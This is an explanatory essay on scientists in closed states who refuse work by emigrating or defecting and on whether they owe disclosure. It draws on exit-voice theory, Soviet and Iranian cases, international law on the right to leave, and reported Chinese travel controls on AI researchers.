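# Leaving as refusal: emigration, defection and the duty to disclose for scientists in closed states

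## What does it mean to refuse by leaving?

Emigration and defection are among the few ways a scientist working for an authoritarian government can stop taking part in a programme she thinks is wrong. In a more open country she could resign, talk to a newspaper, testify to a parliamentary committee or go to court. Where the government punishes all of these, leaving may be her only way to object, and the government may try to block that too. Scientists in the Soviet weapons programmes faced this situation during the Cold War, and reports of travel controls on leading artificial intelligence researchers in China have raised the issue again. The two questions are whether leaving is an adequate response to a programme she objects to, and whether a scientist who gets out also owes the outside world an account of what she knows.

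Here, a *closed state* is one that punishes people who publicly refuse or criticise government work, and can require them to get its permission before they leave. *Refusal* means withholding one's work from a programme because one judges the programme wrong or dangerous, so a chemist who stops work because she is ill or her laboratory has run out of money has not refused. A scientist can also refuse without leaving the country, by asking for a transfer or letting a project go slowly, and in a closed state either is safer than refusing openly.

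*Exit* means ending one's participation by leaving, and from here on it means leaving the country unless the text says otherwise. *Emigration* is the broadest term. It covers anyone who goes to live in another country, with or without permission, and many emigrants never break with the state they came from. A *defector* leaves without permission and puts herself under the protection of another state, usually a rival. *Non-return* describes a person who travels abroad with permission, for example to a conference, and does not go home. Because permission to travel does not include permission to settle abroad, a non-returner who seeks a rival's protection is also a defector.

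*Disclosure* means revealing to outsiders what a programme is doing, whether secretly to a government or in public. None of the words for leaving implies it, since even a defector can tell her hosts nothing. Disclosure also doesn't require leaving, because someone who stays can tell a newspaper everything.

### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for the choice between leaving and objecting comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a party, a marriage or a state gets worse, the people in it can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can complain, organise and protest, which he called voice and defined as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. Loyalty is whatever makes people slow to leave.

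Hirschman's main claim was that exit tends to weaken voice. The political theorist Heins (2020) explains why in *Can the refugee speak?* One person can decide to leave quickly and alone, while voice takes cooperation and practice and weakens without use. When leaving is easy, discontented people go and never learn to argue. Voice suffers even more when leaving is impossible, because it works only if the speaker can credibly threaten to go. People who cannot leave (Heins mentions members of the mafia and citizens of walled-in East Germany) therefore end up silent too. The conditions for voice are best when leaving is possible but something, such as loyalty, makes people hesitate.

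Hirschman's theory of exit and voice fits shops better than police states. He later wrote that he had taken exit to be "generally costless" except where loyalty holds people back, and voice to be the costlier option, and he acknowledged cases where exit is costly for other reasons. A scientist with a security clearance in a closed state is an extreme case. She can lose her career or her liberty by speaking out or by leaving, and leaving can also put the relatives who stay behind at risk.

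Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned the argument into a small game that makes these costs explicit. Citizens and leaders disagree over a policy, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Citizens receive that value and leaders receive the remainder. If the citizens leave, they get *c* and the leaders get *s*, which add up to less than 1, so both sides could do better if the citizens stayed. The citizens first choose whether to exercise voice, which in the model means organising at a cost *w*. If they organise, they bargain with the leaders, split the gains from staying evenly, and obtain a policy worth (1 + *c* − *s*)/2. If they do not, the leaders offer *c*, the least that will keep them from leaving. Organising is therefore worthwhile only when *w* is smaller than the difference, (1 − *c* − *s*)/2.

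Suppose, for illustration, that *c* and *s* are both 0.2. Organised citizens get 0.5 and silent ones get 0.2, so voice is worth up to 0.3 to a citizen. If leaving becomes more attractive and *c* rises to 0.4, organised citizens get 0.6 and silent ones get 0.4, so voice is worth only 0.2. Everybody is better off, but people who would have accepted a loss of 0.25 to organise now stay quiet. Exit can therefore strengthen voice and weaken it at once, because it improves the bargaining position of people who have already organised but reduces the incentive to organise.

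Leaders in Gehlbach's model always want to make voice harder, but they may or may not want to block exit, since blocking it lets them concede less but makes citizens more likely to organise. A government can therefore sensibly push out its noisiest critics while keeping other people in. When a departure hurts the leaders badly, *s* is low and the people who might leave have more to gain from bargaining. The model treats all citizens as identical, but this result extends naturally to individuals. An irreplaceable specialist has more leverage than a clerk, and her government has more reason to stop her from leaving.

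One limit of the model, as Gehlbach points out, is that nobody in it ever leaves, because leaders know exactly what everyone wants and always concede just enough to keep them. Real departures happen partly because governments misjudge people or cannot offer them what they want, and a scientist who objects to the programme itself might not stay for any offer.

### What East Germany changed

For most of its forty years, the German Democratic Republic seemed a clear case of exit weakening voice. East Germans who reached the West automatically became West German citizens and kept their language, and emigration never fell below 10,000 a year, even after the government built the Berlin Wall. The government also pressed some of its most outspoken opponents to leave, a practice Hirschman called "forced exit to reduce voice". Opposition stayed weaker than in Poland. But Gehlbach notes that voice was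 also unusually dangerous in East Germany after Soviet forces put down the 1953 uprising, and that the country had no equivalent of the Polish Catholic Church to shelter dissidents.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border to the West and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, while growing crowds demonstrated in Leipzig and other cities. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) returned to his own theory to explain these events. He wrote that exit and voice had "worked hand in glove after having undermined each other for four decades", and that together they had brought down the regime.

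He explained that when the government could no longer stop its citizens from leaving, it was visibly losing authority, and people who had kept quiet out of fear came to see speaking out as less risky. Gehlbach suggests that East Germans may also not have known how many of their neighbours were unhappy until they saw them go. The sociologist Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, likewise argues that the exodus gave protest a focal point. Loyalty mattered too, because the people most attached to the place felt pushed to speak as others left. Some demonstrators shouted "we want out" and others answered "we're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman had also meant "you won't get rid of us". The two groups did not plan this together, and a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that they were marching separately in Leipzig.

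Emigration reinforced protest only up to a point. Gehlbach cites a study by Pfaff and Kim that compared East German counties and municipalities. More departures went with more protest where few people were leaving, but with less protest where very many were, presumably because the people who might have marched had gone.

The mechanism of 1989 depended on many people leaving in public view. When a single researcher disappears from a secret institute, the ministry knows and her colleagues may guess, but nobody else learns anything from it. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that exit is frequently the only collective action available to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. That is persuasive for trains full of refugees, but much less so for a lone departure that the government can keep out of the news. If the scientist wants others to learn anything from her exit, she will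 usually have to tell them herself.

Hirschman was pessimistic about whether a scientist can still change her state from abroad. He thought of exit and voice as strict alternatives, so that a person who leaves loses the ability to change the state, along with her audience and often her language. Heins thinks this is too rigid, and argues that people can sometimes choose one without wholly giving up the other. Exiles have disagreed too. Hannah Arendt called refugees "the vanguard of their peoples", while Karl Marx, writing from London, mocked his fellow exiles for their imaginary parties and imaginary struggles. A weapons scientist is probably better placed than these journalists and philosophers, because a foreign government can use her knowledge of a particular programme whether or not anyone at home still listens to her. Strictly, though, this is disclosure rather than voice, because it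 acts on the programme through outsiders, while voice works from within.

### Two duties

A scientist who decides that a programme is wrong may have a duty not to contribute to it. She may also have a duty to warn others about it or help stop it. People often confuse these two duties, which leads to mistakes in arguments about scientists who leave.

A scientist's duty not to contribute concerns her own work, so she can meet it by withdrawing, without persuading anybody. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a Tufts University summary of Hirschman's theory, describes one benefit of exit as no longer being complicit in what a group one has left does. *Complicity* here means moral responsibility for a wrong that others carry out and one has contributed to. Leaving prevents new contributions but does not undo old ones, and the methods she developed and the students she trained stay behind.

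The duty to warn concerns what other people will do, and it depends on facts outside the scientist's control, such as whether anyone who heard the warning could act on it, who would suffer reprisals, and whether the details would help somebody else build the same thing. A person can accept this duty and reject the duty to stop contributing, or the reverse. Someone who thinks we answer chiefly for our own actions will conclude that a scientist who has stopped work has done what morality strictly requires, and that speaking out would be admirable but optional. Those who think we also answer for harms we could easily prevent will find silence after leaving hard to excuse. They may even prefer that she stay in the laboratory, still contributing, if she can get warnings out from there.

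Hirschman fled Berlin in April 1933, aged 17, because of his Jewish family background. He had contributed nothing to the regime he was escaping. Yet decades later, in the preface to the German edition of his book, he wrote that its true origin might be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community that he and other young emigrants had left behind. He also thought the feeling intellectually absurd, since nobody, whether they had left or stayed, had any real chance of effective protest. His guilt was about help he had not given rather than anything he had done for the regime, and he dismissed it on the standard ground that a duty to help lapses when nothing one could do would make a difference.

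Leaving and telling are separate choices, so there are four combinations. In the table, "stay" means staying in the country, and a person who stays can still stop the work.

| Choice | Duty not to contribute | Duty to warn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and tell | Met from departure on | Met, if the warning reaches someone able to act | Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet biologist who defected to Britain in 1989 and described a secret biological weapons programme |
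| Leave and stay silent | Met from departure on | Not met | Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the Allied atomic bomb programme, in 1944 without telling his colleagues why |
| Stay and tell | Met only if the person also stops the work | Met, if the warning reaches someone able to act | Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who told the Russian press about a secret nerve-agent programme while living in Moscow |
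| Stay and stay silent | Met only if the person quietly stops the work | Not met | Lev Landau, the Soviet physicist who did calculations for the Soviet bomb under Stalin and withdrew after Stalin's death in 1953 without public protest |

The examples do not fit the table neatly. The wartime United States was not a closed state in the sense defined above, although military secrecy bound Rotblat in a similar way. The entries describe what each man did at the time of his decision, so they leave out Rotblat's decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons afterwards. Landau is in some ways the most instructive of the four, because he eventually refused without leaving or saying anything in public.

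### When a departure is a refusal

Most scientists who leave closed states do so for better pay, safety, or the freedom to publish and to raise their children somewhere else, not to refuse a programme. These are good reasons to move, but we can't infer from them what the person thinks of the work. Hans Bethe lost his post at a German university in 1933 under the Nazi racial laws and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. He had not been part of any German weapons programme that he could refuse. He fled, and calling his departure a refusal, as we do Rotblat's, would make the word useless.

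A workable test is based on why a scientist left and what she did next. Judged by her reason, her departure was a refusal if she would have stopped this work even with pay, safety and freedom as good at home as they were abroad. Being glad of the salary as well does not change this. If she would have carried on, she simply emigrated, and any objection she had was incidental. If her doubts would not have been enough on their own but became decisive once she was also frightened, it seems fair to call her departure a partial refusal.

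Outsiders cannot observe why a scientist left, and the available testimony is unreliable. A defector has good reason to tell her hosts that she left out of conscience, and the state she left has as much reason to say she did it for money. Her conduct before leaving helps somewhat, for instance whether she had tried to get transferred or gave up a comfortable position to go. Her conduct afterwards is usually better evidence, because it is easier to check and harder to fake.

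Leaving is a refusal when the scientist continues to withhold her help afterwards. If she leaves a germ-weapons institute and then advises it by email, or sends it her best students, she has changed little except where she lives. The case is harder if she takes up the same work for a rival government, because it depends on what she objected to. If she thought that nobody should make the weapon, she contradicts herself by joining another team that makes it. If she thought that this particular government should not have it, she can consistently work for its enemy, though she was then refusing the regime rather than the technology.

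A scientist who withdraws her work on principle has refused, even if she never discloses anything. Whether she also had a duty to disclose is a separate question. A refusal can also start at a different time from the departure. A scientist may leave for the money and only refuse two years later, when she turns down an offer to do her old work for a new employer because she has come to think that nobody should do it.

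## How do closed states keep scientists from leaving?

A government can usually keep the few specialists it depends on in the country without guarding the whole border. A scientist needs a passport, perhaps an exit visa and often her employer's approval, and an official can withhold any of these without accusing her of anything. If she gets abroad, the government can still act against her family, confiscate her property and revoke her citizenship. The Soviet Union did all of this at one time or another, so many of the clearest cases are Soviet.

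### Permission and passports

An *exit ban* is an official decision that stops a named person from leaving the country. *Travel approval* is a less strict control under which a scientist must ask permission before each trip, and officials may grant it for years and then refuse. George Gamow, a young Soviet physicist who had explained radioactive decay with quantum mechanics, was allowed to work in Copenhagen and Cambridge in the late 1920s. But when he came home in 1931 to renew his visa, officials refused to let him attend a conference in Rome, according to the encyclopedia entry *Gamow, George*. He spent the next two years teaching in Leningrad and looking for another way to leave.

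In 1932 George Gamow and his wife, Lyubov Vokhminzeva, tried to paddle a kayak about 170 miles across the Black Sea to Turkey. The wind drove them back in less than 36 hours. George Washington University's *George Gamow* relies on his own account, in which he persuaded the authorities that bad weather had spoiled the boat's sea trials. A later attempt also failed. The government then appointed him to represent the Soviet Union at the Solvay conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels in October 1933.

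Permission for Gamow alone might not have been enough, since leaving his wife behind would have given him a strong reason to return. He used his acquaintance with Nikolai Bukharin, a senior official responsible for science, to get an interview with Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man. Molotov agreed that she could go too, and the couple did not come back.

Gamow hid his decision for as long as he could. The experimental physicist Pyotr Kapitsa (Kapitza), then working in Cambridge, advised him to ask Moscow only for a temporary extension, so that officials would get used to his absence as to a "chronic disease". Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, found that the Academy of Sciences granted Gamow one more year. When George Washington University offered him a post in 1934, he asked for the title of visiting professor, because his passport let him stay abroad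 legally for only a year and he did not want to look like a defector.

Kapitsa was less careful. He had lived in Cambridge since 1921 with official permission, kept his Soviet citizenship, and gone home on holiday almost every year since 1926. In August 1934 he went again, to see his mother in Leningrad and his colleagues in Kharkov. At the end of September, as he prepared to return to his new laboratory, the authorities told him he could not leave.

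Officials seized the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa's passport on Stalin's order, according to the Kapitza Institute's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled Stalin saying that they should plead with Kapitsa first and take the passport only as a last resort. Kozhevnikov found no document proving Stalin's involvement, though the officials who dealt with Kapitsa behaved as if somebody above them had already decided. Ernest Rutherford, Kapitsa's patron in Cambridge, protested in a letter to *The Times*, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. He conceded that the Soviet authorities had "a legal claim" on Kapitsa's services and objected mainly to the lack of warning.

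Kapitsa's guesses about the reason reached Cambridge through the physicist Paul Dirac, who memorised them because he feared that officials would confiscate a letter. Kapitsa thought that a false report of war work had reached Moscow, that his abilities would be useful in a war, and that Gamow had demanded the same freedom to live abroad that Kapitsa enjoyed. Kozhevnikov found no evidence that Gamow had mentioned Kapitsa, but thinks officials may reasonably have suspected that Kapitsa would also stay away for good. If so, Kapitsa lost his freedom to travel because Gamow left, and a scientist thinking of leaving has to consider such harm to her colleagues. Kozhevnikov also thinks the change in policy affected more than these two men. By 1938 the government had broken off almost all foreign scientific contact, so Kapitsa would have had to choose between exile and return within a year or two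 anyway.

After Soviet officials kept Kapitsa in the country, he thought of switching to physiology. They strongly objected, perhaps because they suspected him of avoiding work that might help Soviet industry. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it, but he could not resume research until the autumn of 1936. He did not travel abroad again until 1965, according to EBSCO.

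### Secrets and waiting periods

A weapons designer can carry the most valuable part of a programme out of the country in her head, and she might reveal it under pressure or for money even if she left with no intention of doing so. This is the best argument for keeping people with secret knowledge at home, and it applies to democracies too. Democratic governments also make people with security clearances report their foreign trips. In closed states, travel restrictions tend to last longer and are harder to challenge, and officials can apply them to people who are merely troublesome.

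Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1975 and applied to travel to Oslo to receive it. On 12 November the head of the Moscow visa office refused because Sakharov knew "extremely important state and military secrets", according to the underground journal Chronicle of Current Events, in *Sakharov's Friends & Foes, Dec '75* (1975). A former Reuters correspondent, writing in The Moscow Times (2010), remembered him leaving the building looking crushed and angry. Sakharov replied to the refusal that he had not done secret work for many years, had never spoken about it publicly and never would.

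Sakharov's promise could not settle the matter, because a government cannot verify what someone will say abroad. A better objection was that the government applied its secrecy rule inconsistently. According to a report in Papers Past, his wife, Yelena Bonner, told reporters in Florence that he had had no contact with secrets since 1968, while scientists still doing secret research travelled often if the government found them politically harmless. She was not a neutral witness, but the Soviet press was then calling her husband a Judas, and the secrecy rule would have kept him at home whether or not anyone feared he would reveal nuclear secrets. *Kantorovich reticent*, also in Papers Past, records that the government let another Soviet laureate, the economist Leonid Kantorovich, go to Stockholm for his prize, which proves only that it did not object to Nobel prizes as such.

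The refusal kept Sakharov in the country but did not silence him. Bonner, who was already in the West for eye treatment, accepted the prize and read out his words. *Sakharov smuggled Nobel Prize speech to Oslo via embassy ploy*, by Fouche and Adomaitis, describes Norwegian diplomatic papers that show how he got them to her. He telephoned the Norwegian embassy in Moscow, met a diplomat on the pavement outside, and handed over the typescripts while a policeman watched.

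The same rule stopped many Jewish scientists who applied to emigrate to Israel in the 1970s. The government refused them on the ground that they knew secrets, and they became known as refuseniks. Veniamin Levich, an electrochemist and corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences, applied in 1972 and did not get out until 1978. While he waited, he wrote an open letter to the seventy-two Academy members who had signed a declaration against Sakharov's prize. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied in 1971 and waited until 1988. Applying was dangerous because the state learned that the applicant wanted to leave while he was still in its power, and he often lost his job. A scientist who meant to refuse a programme by emigrating legally had to reveal her wish to leave years before she could go.

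A *declassification period* is the time after leaving secret work during which a person may not travel abroad or take certain jobs. A fixed period is an improvement on refusing exit on secrecy grounds with no time limit. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev promised the United Nations that the Soviet Union would put strict time limits on such refusals and allow appeals. Russia's exit law of 1996 then set the limit at five years from a person's last contact with highly classified information, and let a commission extend it to ten. The rule was still in force in 2025.

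A time limit on the exit ban helps a scientist who wants to leave, but every new contact with secret material can restart the clock. Leaving therefore begins with quietly refusing secret work at home, and she must then spend years in the country as someone who has visibly given it up. The wait also makes her departure safer for the state than it seems, since much of what she knows will be out of date by the time she can tell anyone.

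Since December 2023, Russians under an exit restriction have also had to hand in their passports, so what happened to Kapitsa is now standing policy. Foreign contact can be dangerous even for scientists who come home. Russian prosecutors have brought treason charges against three specialists in hypersonic flight from a single institute in Novosibirsk. Their colleagues protested in a 2023 open letter that the institute had checked the men's articles and conference talks for secrets beforehand. If the colleagues are right, permission to speak abroad no longer protects a scientist from prosecution.

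### Punishment for staying away

*Soviet's Penalty* (1929), a cable from Moscow dated 22 November and printed in the Sun (Auckland), reported a decree that threatened Soviet citizens working in Soviet institutions abroad with death and the confiscation of all their property if they refused an order to return. The following April the Soviet Consul-General in London ordered about ten employees of the trade delegation back to Moscow, then reminded them of these penalties. Papers Past's *Rights of Nationals* records that they were technical workers and office assistants, so the threat was not limited to senior officials who might take secrets with them.

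A death sentence mainly affects people who are still deciding whether to return and those who might later change their minds, because it does little to someone already safe abroad. Someone who hesitates past the deadline can no longer go home, so the decree may well have turned some waverers into permanent exiles. Its wording covered staff of Soviet institutions abroad, not conference delegates like Gamow. The Academy expelled him in 1938 and the government took away his citizenship, but by then he was a professor in Washington, and he became an American citizen soon afterwards.

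The Academy usually began by asking scientists abroad whether they would return. In September 1936 its permanent secretary wrote to Vladimir Ipatiev, a chemist who had been working abroad since 1930, and asked for a "clear and sincere answer" on whether he felt bound to work for his country. If he did, he had to return as soon as possible, and the Academy would give him good conditions. If he did not, the Academy and "the whole nation" would draw the proper conclusions. The Academy did not offer him a way to stay abroad on good terms, though Kapitsa had lived that way for thirteen years.

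A state that wants to do more than impose a legal penalty on a scientist who has left must reach them abroad, and the easiest way is often a phone call from home.

### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri was a young Iranian radiation safety researcher who visited sites connected with the nuclear programme and worked at Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which has ties to the defence ministry. In June 2009 he disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, leaving his wife and small son in Iran. A year later he appeared in three videos recorded in the United States. He said in one that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, in another that he was studying there freely, and in the last that he had escaped his guards and that the claim to be free was a lie. In July 2010 he walked into the Iranian interests section at the Pakistani embassy in Washington and asked to go home. Officials in Tehran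 welcomed him with flowers. Iran later arrested him, convicted him of spying in a secret trial and hanged him in August 2016.

How Amiri left is in dispute. He told reporters in Tehran that agents had seized him in Medina, tortured him and offered him $50 million to stay in America. American officials told the Associated Press that he had come of his own free will and left behind the $5 million they had paid him (*Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery*, The Jordan Times, 2016). One official involved in the case told Reuters that the CIA had recruited him inside Iran, used the pilgrimage to get him out, and given him a new identity and a house in Arizona (*Executed Iranian nuclear scientist unfairly tried, said he was innocent — mother*, The Jordan Times, 2016). Sarfaraz (2010), in *Was Amiri a Double Agent?*, suspected that he had been working for Iranian intelligence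 all along.

Amiri's execution is hard to reconcile with the theory that he was a double agent. It is also hard to reconcile with a kidnapping, unless Iran hanged him for what he gave away under duress. A voluntary departure fits the execution better. Private emails among Hillary Clinton's advisers, written while she was Secretary of State, support part of the American account, though they do not settle how he arrived. One email appears to describe Amiri as unhappy with how long the arrangements for his departure were taking, which suggests that by July 2010 nobody in Washington was trying to hold him.

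Accounts differ even more on why Amiri went back. The Reuters official said that he missed his son and ignored warnings that he would probably face prison or worse. American intelligence sources told ABC in 2010, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, that he had telephoned home and that on a second call an Iranian intelligence officer answered and threatened to harm the boy unless Amiri recorded a video claiming he had been kidnapped. According to Snopes (2016), the *New York Times* also reported that Iranian intelligence had prompted the first video and that the CIA had produced the reply.

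After landing, Amiri said that his family had been "completely free" and that the Iranian government had supported them financially (WBUR 2010). His denial carries little weight because he made it in Tehran, with his son beside him and the security services in control of what happened to him next. Relatives who live on the government's money are also easy to threaten. His family reportedly told the Iranian site Saham News that they "had been taken hostage" a month before his return, as cited by IBTimes UK in *Executed scientist was under 'psychological pressure' to reveal Iran's nuclear secrets*.

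His mother's testimony is the most useful, because she had something to lose by giving it. In *Mother of Executed Iranian Scientist Describes Last Visit With Son*, she told the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran that intelligence officials ordered the family to keep quiet for six months, then told them to take a minibus to Tehran and protest outside the Saudi embassy. After that, she said, officials dictated everything the family heard and said. She did not describe a threat to the child, but officials with that much control over the family could plainly have made one. Authorities arrested his father in 2015 for talking to foreign reporters. She had stayed silent for years because officials kept telling her that her son would soon be free.

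Amiri most likely left willingly and returned because of some mixture of longing and pressure, though the evidence for pressure comes mostly from anonymous officials with a reason to blame Tehran. In 2010 one American official called his information "useful", according to Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016), while others doubted that he had known much. Nothing suggests that he left because he objected to the nuclear programme, so by the test of motive his departure was probably not a refusal. But a scientist who did leave on principle would be just as exposed, because her hosts could give her a house and a new name but could do very little for a son still in Iran.

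Iran's government still treats its scientists' contacts abroad as a security matter. In August 2025 the judiciary announced that it had hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher, for spying for Israel, and alleged that he had met Israeli intelligence officers in Vienna.

### The right to leave

International law supports the right to leave. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the Soviet Union abstained in the vote. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made the right a treaty obligation. It allows a government to restrict departure only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights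 and freedoms of others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets "national security" narrowly as a reason to stop people from leaving a country. *General Comment No. 27* (1999) states that a restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work, must be in proportion to the interest at stake, and must not give officials unfettered discretion. A state would fail this test if it stopped someone, such as a weapons scientist, from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'". The Committee applied the same view to draft legislation in its *Concluding Observations* on one government's report, and asked that government to remove the clause on holders of state secrets altogether.

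The word "merely" implies that a state may sometimes detain a person at the border because of what she knows, but the Committee required a reason specific to her. Presumably, the state would have to identify what she knows that is still sensitive and explain why a shorter restriction or a secrecy agreement would not be enough. The visa office gave Sakharov no such reason. A blanket five-year wait is harder to judge. It is written in law and has an end, but it applies to everyone with a certain clearance whether or not their knowledge still matters, and the Committee asked for a decision on the individual case.

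The Committee also held that the right to leave includes the right to a passport and covers short trips as well as emigration. It was concerned about obstacles familiar to refuseniks, including demands for supporting statements from employers or relatives, unreasonable delays, the sacking of applicants and the expulsion of their children from school.

Most of the states discussed here accepted these obligations. The Soviet Union and East Germany ratified the Covenant in 1973, and Iran in 1975. Russia inherited the Soviet commitment. The Covenant took effect only in March 1976, four months after the visa office turned Sakharov away. The General Comment came a decade after his death. Such comments are authoritative interpretations, but they do not bind governments as the Covenant does.

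A scientist can bring her own complaint to the Committee only if her state has accepted a separate protocol. The Soviet Union accepted it in 1991, in its last months, and Iran never has. Even a successful complaint would probably take years and end in a finding that the government could ignore. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it, whatever its current rules for AI researchers. It has only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

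## What travel restrictions do Chinese AI researchers face?

China controls the travel of its leading AI researchers through both published law and private instructions to them. Outsiders know of the instructions only from news reports that rely on anonymous sources. The published law does not clearly authorise the instructions, so a researcher who wants to leave because she objects to her work may not be able to find out which rule is stopping her.

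### What journalists have reported

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a later Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, describes this as advice rather than a ban. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that some staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek no longer held their own passports. Accounts that date the DeepSeek measure to 2026 confuse it with later restrictions.

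In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. According to its sources, they included start-up founders, researchers and executives, whom officials had chosen for their importance to the country rather than only for their rank or employer. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need permission. China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. State-owned companies commonly hold their senior executives' passports, but it was unusual to extend such controls to private companies.

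On 29 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the requirement to get Beijing's approval, even for short trips, now also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives (reprinted in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Agencies had only recently begun to notify people, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered every listed person's family. The rule is presumably meant to give researchers a reason to come home. Soviet officials gave up that leverage over Gamow when they let his wife travel with him.

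China very probably has some travel controls on leading AI staff, because three separate newsrooms have reported versions of them. The details are less certain. Bloomberg broke the news of both the approval requirement and its extension to families, so the second story does not independently confirm the first. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment on either story, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer in May. Bloomberg published no written instruction and could not say how many people the requirement covers.

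Needing approval to travel is also different from being banned from leaving, though people retelling the story often confuse the two. A day after Bloomberg's September report, the Slovenian magazine Monitor published *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), with a headline stating that leading AI experts may not travel abroad. The article itself explains that they need permission. How much the difference matters to a researcher depends on how often officials refuse, which Bloomberg did not report.

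### The Manus case

Journalists have reported one actual exit ban on people in the AI industry, and it arose from the sale of Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision). Manus started in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, signed a deal to buy it for US$2 billion, according to Bloomberg. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, then led a security review.

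During their investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Bloomberg. The government stopped the deal in April 2026. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), reports that the government blocked the purchase. Bloomberg reports that it ordered the deal unwound, which suggests that the sale had at least partly gone through.

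These accounts give no sign that the two founders objected to what Manus was making. They wanted to sell the company, so their case is not a refusal. It shows that moving a company's headquarters abroad gives little protection to people who are in China, just as thirteen years in Cambridge did not protect Kapitsa once he was in Leningrad. It also shows that officials could stop technology founders from leaving before the new exit rules of September 2026 took effect. Bloomberg's summary does not give the legal basis for stopping them.

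Bloomberg's sources said the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus, but that officials became more afraid of losing technology and talent after the sale. Both can be true, since the *Wall Street Journal* and The Information had reported travel controls months before Meta signed.

### The published law

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lists the people who may not leave China, including criminal suspects, people serving sentences, and people whom a court has barred because of an unresolved civil case. The fifth item lets central government departments bar anyone whose departure they decide may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treat this item as the existing basis for security-related exit restrictions in *In-Depth Analysis of State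 Council Order No. 841* (2026).

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, applies to people whose posts give them access to state secrets. They need approval to travel abroad, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major damage to national interests. People who leave such posts enter a declassification period. Unlike Russia's law, China's does not set the length of this period. An engineer at a private AI company is covered only if her post involves state secrets, for example because the company does classified work for the government.

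State Council Order No. 841 is the newest of the three. The State Council is China's cabinet, and Premier Li Qiang signed the order, as Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July. It took effect on 15 September 2026. Much of it concerns travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that handle people's paperwork, but Article 4 adds three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen at the border:

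- The police have detained her for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- She has done something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts from six months to three years, counted from her return to China.
- She has breached rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The Commerce Ministry and other central departments can then stop her from leaving.

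The translation of the last ground is from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which also prints the Chinese text. Article 4 gives no time limit for a ban on this ground, as the lawyer Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. So unlike a person who obtained a passport by fraud, an engineer who broke an export rule cannot work out when she will be free to travel.

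The technology ground requires an actual breach of a rule but only a possible danger, so officials need much less evidence for the second condition. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that the ministry in charge of export control makes the decision rather than the immigration service. He therefore reads the provision as a way to enforce export rules by restricting people's movement.

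News agencies simplified Article 4, with Reuters making it sound broader than it is and the Associated Press making it sound narrower. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) opens by describing a bar on citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security. It mentions export violations further down, but the opening leaves out the breach, so someone who read only that part would think the Commerce Ministry could use Article 4 against any talented engineer. The Associated Press included the breach but left out the word "may", describing an action that endangers security, so its readers would think the ministry had to show actual danger.

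### Why a person may not know about a ban

Article 6 of Order 841 normally requires whoever imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing. The notice must give the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the decision. This applies to exit bans in general, so it should also help people whom officials stop under the older Article 12.

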